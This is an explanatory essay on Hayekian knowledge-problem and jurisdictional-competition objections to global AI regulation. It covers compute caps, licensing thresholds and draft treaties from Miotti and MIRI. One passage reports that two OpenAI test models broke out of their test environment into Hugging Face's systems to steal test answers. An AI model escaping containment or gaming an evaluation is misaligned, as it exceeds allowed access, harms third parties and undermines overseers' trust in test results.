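# Knowledge-problem and jurisdictional-competition objections to global regulation of technology and AI

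## What do the two objections say, and which AI limits are they aimed at?

Global regulation of a technology means rules that all or nearly all countries apply to the same product or activity. Such rules already cover nuclear materials, chemical weapons and gases that damage the ozone layer, and since 2023 researchers, company heads and some governments have called for similar rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Economists in the classical liberal tradition have two standing objections to such schemes. The first is the knowledge problem. Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1930s and 1940s that the knowledge needed for economic decisions is scattered among many people, so no central office can gather it. The second is that a single worldwide rule would end jurisdictional competition, in which governments compete for people, firms and capital that can move to places whose rules they prefer.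 Critics often add that international rules serve as cartels for the governments or firms that write them.

### The arguments, premise by premise

The knowledge objection has four premises.

- K1. Whether to develop a technology, how fast and with what precautions depends on particular facts about its uses, costs and dangers, and those facts lie scattered among many people.
- K2. Some of this knowledge is skill that its holders cannot put into words, and some does not exist until people try things out.
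- K3. A central authority therefore cannot collect it in a usable form, or cannot do so in time.
- K4. An authority that decides without it will usually do worse than people who hold it and decide for themselves within general rules.

It follows that a global authority should not direct how a technology develops. In K4, a general rule is one that a government announces in advance and applies to everyone alike, leaving each person to choose how to act within it. Under a discretionary command, by contrast, an official decides what particular people must do in a particular case. K4 counts against commands much more than against rules, so how strongly it counts against an AI limit depends largely on which of the two the limit resembles.

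People who build AI take the objection seriously. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited "the Hayekian point" that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated trade-offs. He gave an example from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of safety requirements for future models, items that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. For this reason Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were definite enough for binding rules, which amounts to a claim about K3, that enough of the missing knowledge had become available.

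The competition objection has five premises.

- J1. Nobody knows beforehand which rules for a new technology are best.
- J2. When governments choose different rules, others can compare the results and copy what worked.
- J3. People and firms can leave a place whose rules serve them badly, and the prospect of losing them disciplines its government.
- J4. The harm from a bad rule stays mostly in the place that adopted it.
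- J5. One worldwide rule leaves nothing to compare and nowhere to go.

The conclusion is that a worldwide rule will tend to be worse than the best local rules, and that its mistakes will last longer. Economists call the move in J3 "exit", which means leaving one jurisdiction for another rather than arguing for change within it.

J4 is easy to leave out, but the argument is much weaker without it. A spillover is a cost or benefit that one jurisdiction's choice imposes on others who had no say in it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. The damage was small and the case involved two companies, not two countries, but the models reached Hugging Face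 over the open internet, where a border would have made little difference.

### A new medicine

Suppose a company applies to sell a new migraine drug. The agency in charge has to weigh fewer attacks against, say, a slight risk to the heart. Patients know how much risk they would accept for a month without migraine, but the agency does not. Doctors will learn from practice which people tolerate the drug, and the rarest side effects will appear only after many thousands have taken it. The knowledge objection is that the agency has to decide without these facts. It would apply to ten agencies as much as to one, since each would lack the same facts.

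Now suppose the agency is as well informed as possible but is the only one in the world. If it refuses the drug, nobody sees the patients it would have helped, and a company with better evidence has no other agency to try. This loss comes from having a single regulator. The sedative thalidomide is the familiar case. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957, while Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held back approval. Thousands of children in the countries that allowed it had malformed limbs, and the United States largely escaped. A world agency that shared the German view would have spread the disaster everywhere, but one that shared Kelsey's would have prevented it, which is the case for a single strict regulator. J4 more or less held, since the pill injured people where doctors and pharmacists supplied it.

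Separate agencies do not guarantee different results, either. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in both the US and Europe. He recommends harmonizing medical approvals, meaning that several jurisdictions adopt the same rules, because he expects this to speed up testing. A defender of jurisdictional competition would expect harmonization to slow testing, at least in the long run.

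### Compute, thresholds and caps

Most proposed international limits on AI are measured in compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training a large model takes an enormous number of these operations because it repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. One H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand would need about twelve days, though longer in practice because chips spend part of a run waiting for data.

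Regulators cannot easily count software, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad in minutes. Chips are easier to track because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. According to the *Summary* of a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come only from the Dutch firm ASML. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can work out the most compute the site could have used. That figure is a less certain guide to danger, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

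A compute threshold is a stated amount of compute above which some duty applies, and the duties differ a great deal:

- Under a reporting threshold a developer may go ahead but must inform the authority. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of this type: since August 2025, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train has had to notify the European Commission, and it must also assess and reduce the model's risks.
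- Under a licensing threshold the developer needs permission, which depends on showing that the system is safe enough. Amodei's proposal of June 2026 comes close to this. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block the release of one that posed unacceptable risks.
- A compute cap is a ban on training above the stated amount. There is no permission to apply for.

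The knowledge objection applies differently to reporting duties, licensing and caps. A reporting duty gives the authority information, and the authority needs to know little beforehand. Under licensing, officials must judge every system separately, and this is where their ignorance would do the most harm. To set a cap, the authority only has to choose one number, but an error in that number affects everybody at once.

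### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest full text for a worldwide cap. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, modeled it on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. States would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, whose developers would have to show that they follow the required safeguards. The prohibition would cover development, deployment, possession and use by both armies and companies. Governments would report the locations of large concentrations of advanced chips and let inspectors verify the reports.

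Miotti expected the thresholds to go out of date. His draft calls them "imperfect proxies" and has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. He expected them to be lowered, because better methods let developers train dangerous systems with less compute. The parties would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would check compliance, do its own research on powerful AI and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all domains. The draft also bans both kinds of AI at any amount of compute, so inspectors could not check compliance with that ban by measuring compute.

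The cap in Miotti's treaty was severe from the start. Taken literally, it would have outlawed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already in wide use, because it was set at a tenth of the compute used to train that model. GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023 and was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had done so by 2025.

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published its own draft, a pact between the United States and China that other countries could join later. It has the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, and monitoring would start at 10^22 FLOP.

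Proposals from inside the industry followed in 2026 and were much less specific. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published on 28 July by employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,386 signatures by September. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI progress, should that become necessary. It sets no limit and, as Nolan noted, does not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories' reason is that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This bears directly on J3, because the rivalry that is supposed to discipline governments is, in their account, what prevents any one of them from being careful. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, also warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse", which Hayek's followers would endorse.

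In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now. He proposed starting with outside evaluators in each company, then setting common limits among democracies, and then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He excluded a halt to training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had both responded favourably. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow, which is close to the cartel charge.

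The United Nations General Assembly opened a week later. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives the sequence:

- On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of governments led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Counts of the group vary between 20 and 22 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that its leaders wanted mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.
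- On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.
- On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing.

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and proof of sufficient safeguards before each further step in capability. They also praised commercial competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They therefore accept part of the competition objection while asking for a common limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title,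 thought the proposal was a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits. That complaint is fair as far as a cap is concerned, because OpenAI gave no compute figure.

Amodei (2026) published a sequel the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he outlined American legislation and called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary.

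### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no international agreement caps compute or capability. The two treaty texts are drafts by private authors, and the statements of July, September and November are requests.

The nearest thing to a common American standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document calling for four layers of controls and auditing. The accord is legally voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to a note in Amodei's sequel.

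The existing binding rules come from individual governments or the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, and the EU has its AI Act. The US government has also used export controls against particular models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with such controls, and that officials, acting under few published rules, made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. K4 applies most strongly to discretionary commands like these, which a national government issued, so an opponent of global regulation who relies on the knowledge problem has to object to them too.

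### World government, treaty body, pact

None of the proposals above is for a world government, an authority with general power to make and enforce law for everyone. But critics of global AI rules often write as though that were the alternative to competing states.

Miotti's agency would be a treaty body that could inspect, do research and move two thresholds. Governments would keep all other powers. His Article XI expressly lets them regulate systems below the thresholds, or use tests other than compute, such as dangerous capabilities. Countries could therefore still experiment with rules for nearly all uses of AI, but not with a higher cap.

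MIRI's draft has an even narrower membership, beginning as a pact between two states whose joint council decides unanimously. Amodei's June 2026 essay describes a looser coalition of democracies. Each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, but the coalition would deny advanced chips to countries outside it.

The knowledge objection gets stronger as an authority has to make more decisions and harder ones, so it applies much less to a body that sets one number than it would to a world government. The strength of the competition objection depends instead on how much territory a rule covers. A cap that binds every country removes all variety on that one point, even if the body that administers it is modest.

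An agreement can also constrain states that never joined it or that want to leave. Under MIRI's pact, the signatories could impose sanctions on any state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, and could attack its facilities as a last resort. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, cooperate while the others made sure it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

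## Why would a central authority lack the knowledge to steer a technology?

The knowledge problem began as an argument about socialism. Between the two world wars, economists disputed whether a state that owned every factory, mine and machine could decide sensibly how to use them. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that it could not. A planner deciding whether to run a railway through a mountain or around it, for example, must weigh the extra steel and labor for a tunnel against the extra track for a detour and the extra fuel every train would use. That comparison requires a common unit. Money prices provide one, but only where people buy and sell such things, and a state that owns all the steel and machines has no one to buy them from.

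Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, accepted in the 1930s that planners need prices but denied that they need a market in machines and materials to get them. He proposed that a Central Planning Board set a price for each input and that factory managers minimize their costs at those prices. The Board would raise the price of an input in shortage and lower the price of one in surplus. Lange was confident enough to promise Mises a statue in the Board's marble halls, as Hayek recalled in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945).

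Hayek thought Lange had assumed the hardest part, because the managers in Lange's model already know the cheapest way to make each product. Finding that out takes up much of a real manager's working life. Don Lavoie, a historian of the debate, agreed. *Knowledge, Discovery, and Prices* cites his conclusion that Lange and his allies misunderstood the Austrians because they interpreted the objection through a theory that left the problem out. In *The Economic Calculation Debate*, Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, credits the dispute with prompting the modern Austrian view of the market as a process of discovery. That view took decades to develop, and the objection gained new parts during that time.

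### The tin market

Hayek began his 1945 essay by conceding that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. He also granted that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general laws. But his concern was "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a manager's knowledge that a machine is standing idle or a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Such facts change from day to day, and statistics leave them out because a statistician has to count things as alike even when they differ in quality or location.

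In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, and people all over the world use less of it although hardly any of them know why. To illustrate with invented figures, three firms each buy 40 tonnes a month at $30 a kilo. A cannery would switch to aluminum if tin cost more than $33, a bronze foundry would stop buying above $45, and a solder maker, which has no good substitute, would pay up to $60. When a mine closes and supply falls from 120 tonnes to 80, the firms bid the price above $33 and the cannery drops out, which leaves enough for the other two. The cannery's new orders raise the price of aluminum slightly, so makers of window frames use less of it. The cannery would also have dropped out if the mine had stayed open and a new industry had started buying 40 tonnes at $40.

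To impose this result, a planner would need to know all three firms' ceilings. A real market has tens of thousands of users, and many have never worked out their own ceiling because nothing has forced them to. Lange's Board could probably still have found the new price of tin by trial and error, since tin is much the same everywhere and a shortage is easy to notice. Trial and error works much less well for goods that differ from one order to the next. For a technology that is still changing, the Board could not even list the products that needed prices.

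### Three claims that people run together

The tin example is about knowledge that is slow and expensive to transmit. The cannery's ceiling is a number that its manager could mail to a central office. But if every manager did this, many of the numbers would be wrong by the time the office had read all the letters. An agency can reduce this problem by spending money on staff, reporting duties and computers. The more decisions it wants to make, the more it must spend. To choose which AI tools each hospital should buy, for example, it would need reports from every ward.

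Other knowledge cannot be passed on to an authority because the people who have it cannot put it into words. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture, Hayek pointed out that people often could not list their most useful abilities in detail or report them to a government agency. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the same point when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses something wrong when a business owner asks for more time on a loan, but who could not list the signs. A regulator cannot collect such knowledge with questionnaires, but it can hire people who have the skill, or it can test the results and ignore the method, as a driving examiner does. An agency that tests finished AI models does the latter. It can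 learn a good deal about what a model does without sharing the engineers' skill, but rather little about what they should build next.

Hayek's 1968 lecture is mainly about knowledge that does not exist until people compete. He observed that nobody would hold a race if everyone knew the winner in advance, and described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The respondents discovered that they wanted a Walkman only once they could buy one. A regulator who wants to choose a technology's direction cannot solve this problem by collecting more information, because the information does not exist yet. Letting many people try different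 things could produce it, but the regulator would then no longer be choosing the direction.

This last claim is the strongest argument against central direction, but also the hardest to test, as Hayek admitted. We can't measure what share of possible discoveries competition makes, because we don't know what there is to discover. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and Hayek thought history clearly showed that they do. The record of the planned economies supports him on planning a whole economy. It is much weaker evidence against adding one more prohibition to a market economy, because every rich market economy already has thousands.

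### Prediction and measurement

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek argued that the behavior of a system like a market depends on the connections among many different people, so averages cannot replace facts about individuals. He compared it to a ball game between players of about equal skill. A scientist who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Without that knowledge, a spectator who knows the rules can predict the kinds of moves but not who will win. Hayek called such limited forecasts "pattern predictions" and insisted that they were real science because events could prove them false.

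He also warned that social scientists tend to treat whatever they can measure as important. The warning applies with some force to AI limits, whose drafters chose compute largely because inspectors can count it.

Another passage is awkward for opponents of such limits. Hayek wanted governments to treat society as a gardener treats plants, by providing good conditions for growth, rather than trying to shape the result as a craftsman would. But in the physical sciences he saw little objection to attempting the impossible, since even an overconfident experimenter may learn something. People who want to cap AI training believe some experiments in computer science could do enormous harm, a possibility he did not consider in the lecture.

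### From planning to regulation

Unlike a central planner, a regulator sets some limits and leaves the rest to buyers and sellers, so the argument against socialist planning does not automatically apply to regulation. Kirzner tried to extend it to regulation in *The Perils of Regulation* (1978) and restated the case in *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (1982).

Kirzner started from the fact that people in markets constantly misjudge one another. For example, one seller accepts $10 for an item while a buyer across town pays $15 for the same thing. Whoever notices the mistake can profit from it, and corrects it by doing so. Officials, however well-meaning, have no such profit motive to find their own mistakes. A rule also blocks actions that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it. In a later passage, which Boudreaux (2014) quotes in *A good deal of regulation consists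 in creating barriers to entry*, Kirzner describes a man who knows he cannot enter banking and so may not notice opportunities there that would otherwise have seemed obvious to him.

Kirzner (1997) distinguished this kind of noticing, which he called discovery, from deliberate search. A firm can budget for a search because it knows roughly what it lacks, but a discovery is entirely unsuspected. When a rule prevents one, no shortage or glut appears and nobody complains.

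Regulation also prompts discoveries that Kirzner thought "wholly superfluous", chiefly ways around the rule. Benson (2002), in *Regulatory Disequilibrium and Inefficiency*, gives American examples. The Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887 to regulate railroads, could declare a rate illegal but could not set one. Railroads responded by filing a nearly identical rate, which stayed in force until the next ruling. Congress then gave the commission power to set maximum rates, later minimum rates and finally exact rates. When the government capped gasoline prices in the early 1970s, some stations lowered the octane or sold fuel only to customers who also bought an oil change. Full-service stations never returned after the cap ended, which Benson takes as evidence that controls can permanently change an industry's path. Motorists may also have liked cheap self-service, in which case the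 cap accidentally led to a useful discovery.

*Book Review* (1986), a review of Kirzner's work published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market group, concluded that the total cost of an intervention, including the discoveries it prevents, is both immeasurable and unimaginable. Boudreaux adds that even the best study of a regulation will miss this cost. Both are probably right, but a cost that nobody can measure or imagine counts against every rule, including the ones almost everybody wants, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The harm that a good rule prevents is just as invisible. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, and Americans know roughly what harm she spared them only because other countries sold the drug.

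### The regulation that Hayek accepted

Hayek accepted some kinds of regulation. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), his polemic against planning, he wrote that a government could ban certain poisons or require precautions in their use, limit working hours and impose sanitary rules without destroying competition. The rules had to bind all producers equally and could not be a disguised way of controlling prices or quantities. They could then be judged by whether their benefits exceeded their costs. He also thought that prices fail as a guide where the harm falls on outsiders, as with factory smoke or deforestation, and that governments must then find some substitute.

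Taken literally, Kirzner's argument would count against most of this regulation, since even a ban on a poison rules out uses nobody has thought of yet. His 1982 paper includes unsafe toys among the things whose correct quantity officials cannot know.

The two positions are easier to reconcile where there are spillovers. Kirzner judges a market by how well it serves the goals of the people in it, and his mechanism corrects a mistake only when somebody can earn money by correcting it. A person who discovers that smoke is poisoning strangers downwind usually can't earn money by stopping it, so at least for that harm, the market has no discovery process for a rule to stifle. A ban that applies to everyone also leaves each producer free to look for another method. Even so, weighing costs and benefits as Hayek proposes requires some of the knowledge that Kirzner says nobody has, though Hayek evidently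 thought a rough judgment was good enough for poisons.

### The argument applied to AI

Current writers tend to apply the argument to AI regulation in general. In July 2026 the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* responded to an executive order by President Trump that directed federal agencies to develop voluntary frameworks and reporting standards for advanced models. At the time, policymakers in Washington were debating whether federal or state officials should regulate AI. The essay argues that neither can do so effectively because neither has the knowledge "to determine what AI should become". It adds that politics would steadily turn limited oversight into extensive control.

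Deciding what AI should become is a planner's task, but officials can impose a reporting duty or a compute cap without deciding that. To apply to those measures, the essay's argument has to rely on its prediction about politics. That prediction comes from public choice, the branch of economics that treats officials and lobbies as pursuing their own interests, and it needs separate evidence.

Marinho's (2025) Brazilian essay *A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial* ("The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence") argues that no authority could master every stage of the AI supply chain. Lithium comes from Chile, Australia and Argentina, cobalt mostly from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and advanced chips largely from Taiwan. Engineers in several countries design the hardware and software by repeated experiment, and Marinho argues that regulators lack these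 developers' unspoken knowledge. He also fears that early rules would freeze the technology in a poor form and block later improvements, including ones that reduce risk. The supply chain is good evidence that no single authority could run the AI industry, but no government or treaty draft proposes this. His concern about early rules is more relevant to a cap, since safety methods may also need to be tested on large models.

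In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that nobody foresaw the main social effects of new technologies from the printing press to the internet, and that regulators who acted on predictions would have guarded against the wrong effects. He expects predictions about AI's effects on democracy and jobs to fail in the same way. He recommends relying on competition and the rule of law and fixing problems once they appear, and he warns that rules about what AI may say would amount to censorship.

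Cochrane argues persuasively that people have a poor record of predicting technology's effects, but people who could not foresee a technology's harms could not foresee its safety either. His advice to wait and repair the damage works only if the damage can be repaired. Someone could also accept everything he says about incompetent regulators and favor an international pause for that reason, since a pause would require less of officials than detailed regulation.

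Companies have the same problem. Anthropic's safety list left out some of the largest risks, although the people who wrote it were as close to the technology as anyone. Hayek argued that the "man on the spot" knows things the central office does not. That is plausible for what customers want and what a data center costs to run, but less plausible for the dangers of a system that does not exist yet, which the developer may understand little better than the regulator.

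### Forbidding one act and directing an industry

Defenders of limits reply that forbidding one act takes less knowledge than directing an industry. An authority that directs an industry must decide who makes what, by which method and in what amount, and must revise those decisions as conditions change. To forbid one act, it needs to know that the act does more harm than good in nearly every case, and it needs a description of the act that inspectors can apply. It can leave the rest to everyone else. A ban on one use of tin would affect the market much as the discovery of a substitute does. Users would look for other materials, and nobody would have to tell them which.

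Hayek's own distinctions give this reply some support. Whether a certain kind of AI system can escape human control depends on how such systems behave anywhere, so knowing the answer is more like scientific knowledge than like the local knowledge that a particular steamer is sailing half-empty. In 1945 Hayek allowed that experts might be best placed to handle scientific knowledge, though he added that someone still has to choose the experts. Most proposed caps rest on the forecast that people will struggle to control systems far more capable than themselves. This is a pattern prediction, which could be false but can be made without knowing which system will cause the trouble or in what year.

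The benefits lost to the ban are harder to judge than the danger. A poison usually has a few uses, and other substances can often replace it. Companies train large AI models for medicine, programming, research and much else, and a ban would prevent some discoveries of the kind Kirzner had in mind. The authority does not need to know how to run the industry, but it still has to judge whether the danger outweighs the lost benefits. If the danger is a real chance of catastrophe, a rough estimate of those benefits is enough. If the danger is moderate, such as a rise in fraud, the benefits could be larger or smaller than the harm, and an authority that cannot see them may well misjudge which.

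A prohibition can also gradually turn into direction. The railroad commission began by striking down individual rates and ended by setting all of them. An AI authority that grants exemptions, writes new definitions whenever developers find a way around the old ones, and moves its limit every year will need to know more and more about the industry.

### Does AI itself weaken the argument?

Supporters of central planning have long hoped that computers would solve the knowledge problem. Late in his life, Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought an electronic computer could solve a planner's equations in under a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet leadership for the same purpose. The CIA set up a task force to study the threat, but the Soviet authorities balked at the cost, which Cosmos Institute puts at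 more than a trillion dollars in today's money. Neither Lange's computer nor Glushkov's network was fully tried, so their absence is poor evidence on whether they could have worked.

The latest version of this hope rests on AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI could erode the traditional advantages of decentralization. According to Cosmos Institute's summary, their reasons are that AI can process immense amounts of information and can turn unspoken skill into data through cameras, sensors and language.

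Cosmos Institute argues that a central authority would still lack the facts it needs, however much computing power it had. Hayek would have agreed that computing power was not the obstacle. In 1968 he granted that an economy could produce more if someone could enter everyone's knowledge into a central computer, and in 1974 he said that computers would make the calculation easy once the facts were in. The essay points out that somebody has to decide what to record, and may keep the transcript of a loan meeting but leave out the handshake. It also borrows Kirzner's story of a mother who has information but doesn't think to use it. She pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together from things in her kitchen.

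These answers differ in strength. AI clearly makes local facts easier to transmit and read. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also have a good case on unspoken skill. Polanyi thought that learning the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute replies that reading people is a different kind of task from driving, and that nothing in AI's current course suggests systems able to replace markets. This is a forecast, and similar forecasts about AI have a poor record. Cosmos Institute has a better case about knowledge that doesn't exist until someone tries something. A planner with excellent AI would still have to put a new product like the Walkman on sale to learn whether people wanted it. Companies and customers will have AI too, so the economy the planner is trying to follow may change faster.

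Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, raised two other points in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. First, even a planner who could do all the calculations would hold dangerous power. Stalin, he noted, had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain while some five million people starved. Second, if most people come to get their information from a few AI models, the firms that own those models become a sort of central office. Acemoglu therefore uses Hayek's argument to support regulation, as a way to keep knowledge and power dispersed. Marinho, who was replying to an earlier essay by Acemoglu, expects regulation to concentrate them instead, because large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and their smaller rivals often cannot.

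An agency that oversees AI would have a narrower task than planning an economy, and AI tools could help it read developers' reports and test their models. Licensing in particular would then depend less on what the agency's staff know. But a cap on AI would also limit the agency's own tools, unless the treaty let it build more powerful AI for its own use, as Miotti's draft does.

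## Is a compute cap a general rule or a discretionary command?

A compute cap by itself comes close to what Hayek meant by a general rule. But MIRI's draft treaty adds permissions, exemptions and emergency powers to its cap, so officials would decide case by case about nearly every sizable new model.

### Hayek's tests

Hayek worked out the difference between a law and a command in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). An ideal command settles exactly what its recipient must do, so his own knowledge is of no use to him. An ideal law gives people one more fact to reckon with, such as that arson leads to jail, and leaves them to make their own plans. Most real measures fall somewhere between the two, and Hayek had several tests for placing them:

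- A law is general. It describes kinds of acts and names no particular people, places or things.
- People know it in advance. In *The Road to Serfdom* Hayek had already wanted governments bound by "rules fixed and announced beforehand".
- It applies equally to everyone, including those who make and enforce it, and nobody has the power to grant exceptions.
- It is usually a prohibition, a point to which he returned in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982), a work he first published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979.
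- It does not aim at a particular result. The lawgiver cannot foresee whom it will help or harm.

Equality is the hardest of these to check, because a clever drafter can use general terms to single out one person. Hayek cited a German tariff of 1902 that described Swiss cows without naming Switzerland. It set a special rate for brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 meters above sea level that spent a month each summer above 800 meters.

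He also accepted that officials need some discretion and had a practical test for how much. An independent judge with no stake in current policy should be able to say whether the law required exactly what the official did.

Rules of this kind require less knowledge from the ruler because they divide the work. The head of a household who orders every task must understand each one, but a head who gives standing instructions can leave the details to the people who know them. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* adds that rules that have evolved carry information from many people, much as prices do. A compute cap lacks this advantage because a few drafters would have chosen it recently, and no earlier generation has tried it.

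### The MIRI draft, article by article

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with notes. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body. In the table, a number of "H100s" means chips with the same total computing capacity as that many Nvidia H100s.

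| Article | Main provisions | Nearest to |
|---|---|---|
| I | Forbids building superintelligence, and activities that "materially advance" toward it | A prohibition in vague terms |
| II and IV | Ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23 | A general rule |
| IV | Requires approval for each training run above 10^22 FLOP; lets the technical body exempt activities it considers safe | Case-by-case decisions |
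| III and XIV | Let the technical body change the limits, subject to veto by either government; let the Council amend the treaty by consensus | Rule-making by officials |
| V | Requires owners to keep clusters of more than 16 H100s at declared sites, and governments to register them within 120 days and update the register every 90 | A general rule, though each transfer of chips needs approval |
| VI | Puts chip factories under monitoring; lets the Council limit yearly output | A mixture |
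| VII | Provides for inspectors, cameras and sensors; requires operators to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify | Mostly discretion |
| VIII | Restricts research on AI methods and chips | Mostly discretion |
| IX | Provides for penalties for banned research, interviews with researchers and checks on where they work | Measures aimed at particular people |
| X | Allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, if the Council agrees to each | A fixed limit on a discretionary power |
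| XI | Gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it; makes the Council the judge | Fixed deadlines, discretionary judgment |
| XII | Allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes | Discretion, with review afterwards |
| XIII | Lets the technical body test models trained within the limits | Discretion, mainly to gather information |
| XV | Lets a member leave on twelve months' notice, after it gives up or disables its large chip clusters | A general rule |

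Article VI's limit on chip output is the clearest case of the government quantity controls that Hayek rejected in principle. He objected that someone then has to decide how much each firm may make or buy, a decision that can't be made by a general rule. Under a world quota, officials would have to divide production between Nvidia and its rivals. Auctioning production rights would avoid that choice, but officials would still have to set the total.

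### Three training runs

An example with three invented developers shows how the numbers work. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate training compute as six operations per parameter (an internal number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

- A university lab trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the lab needs no permission.
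- A start-up plans 20 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. That would take 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, and the start-up needs approval.
- A large company plans 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. That would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and nobody may train it.

Like a driver who sees a speed limit, the large company can work out before spending anything that its training run would be illegal. A judge could reach the same answer without forming an opinion about the model. The lab can be equally sure that its own run is legal.

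The registration rule is just as definite. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They chose the size so that a developer with an unregistered cluster could hardly reach the cap and almost no private individual would have to register.

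The start-up, by contrast, must report its plans beforehand and give officials supervised access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. Article IV lists no conditions under which they must approve it. If the run goes ahead, the technical body can halt it if it sees "worrisome" abilities or behavior.

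The start-up is also limited to methods on an approved list. A law in Hayek's sense forbids certain acts and leaves people free to do anything else, including things nobody has thought of. An approved list forbids every method that isn't on it, so it rules out any method not yet invented.

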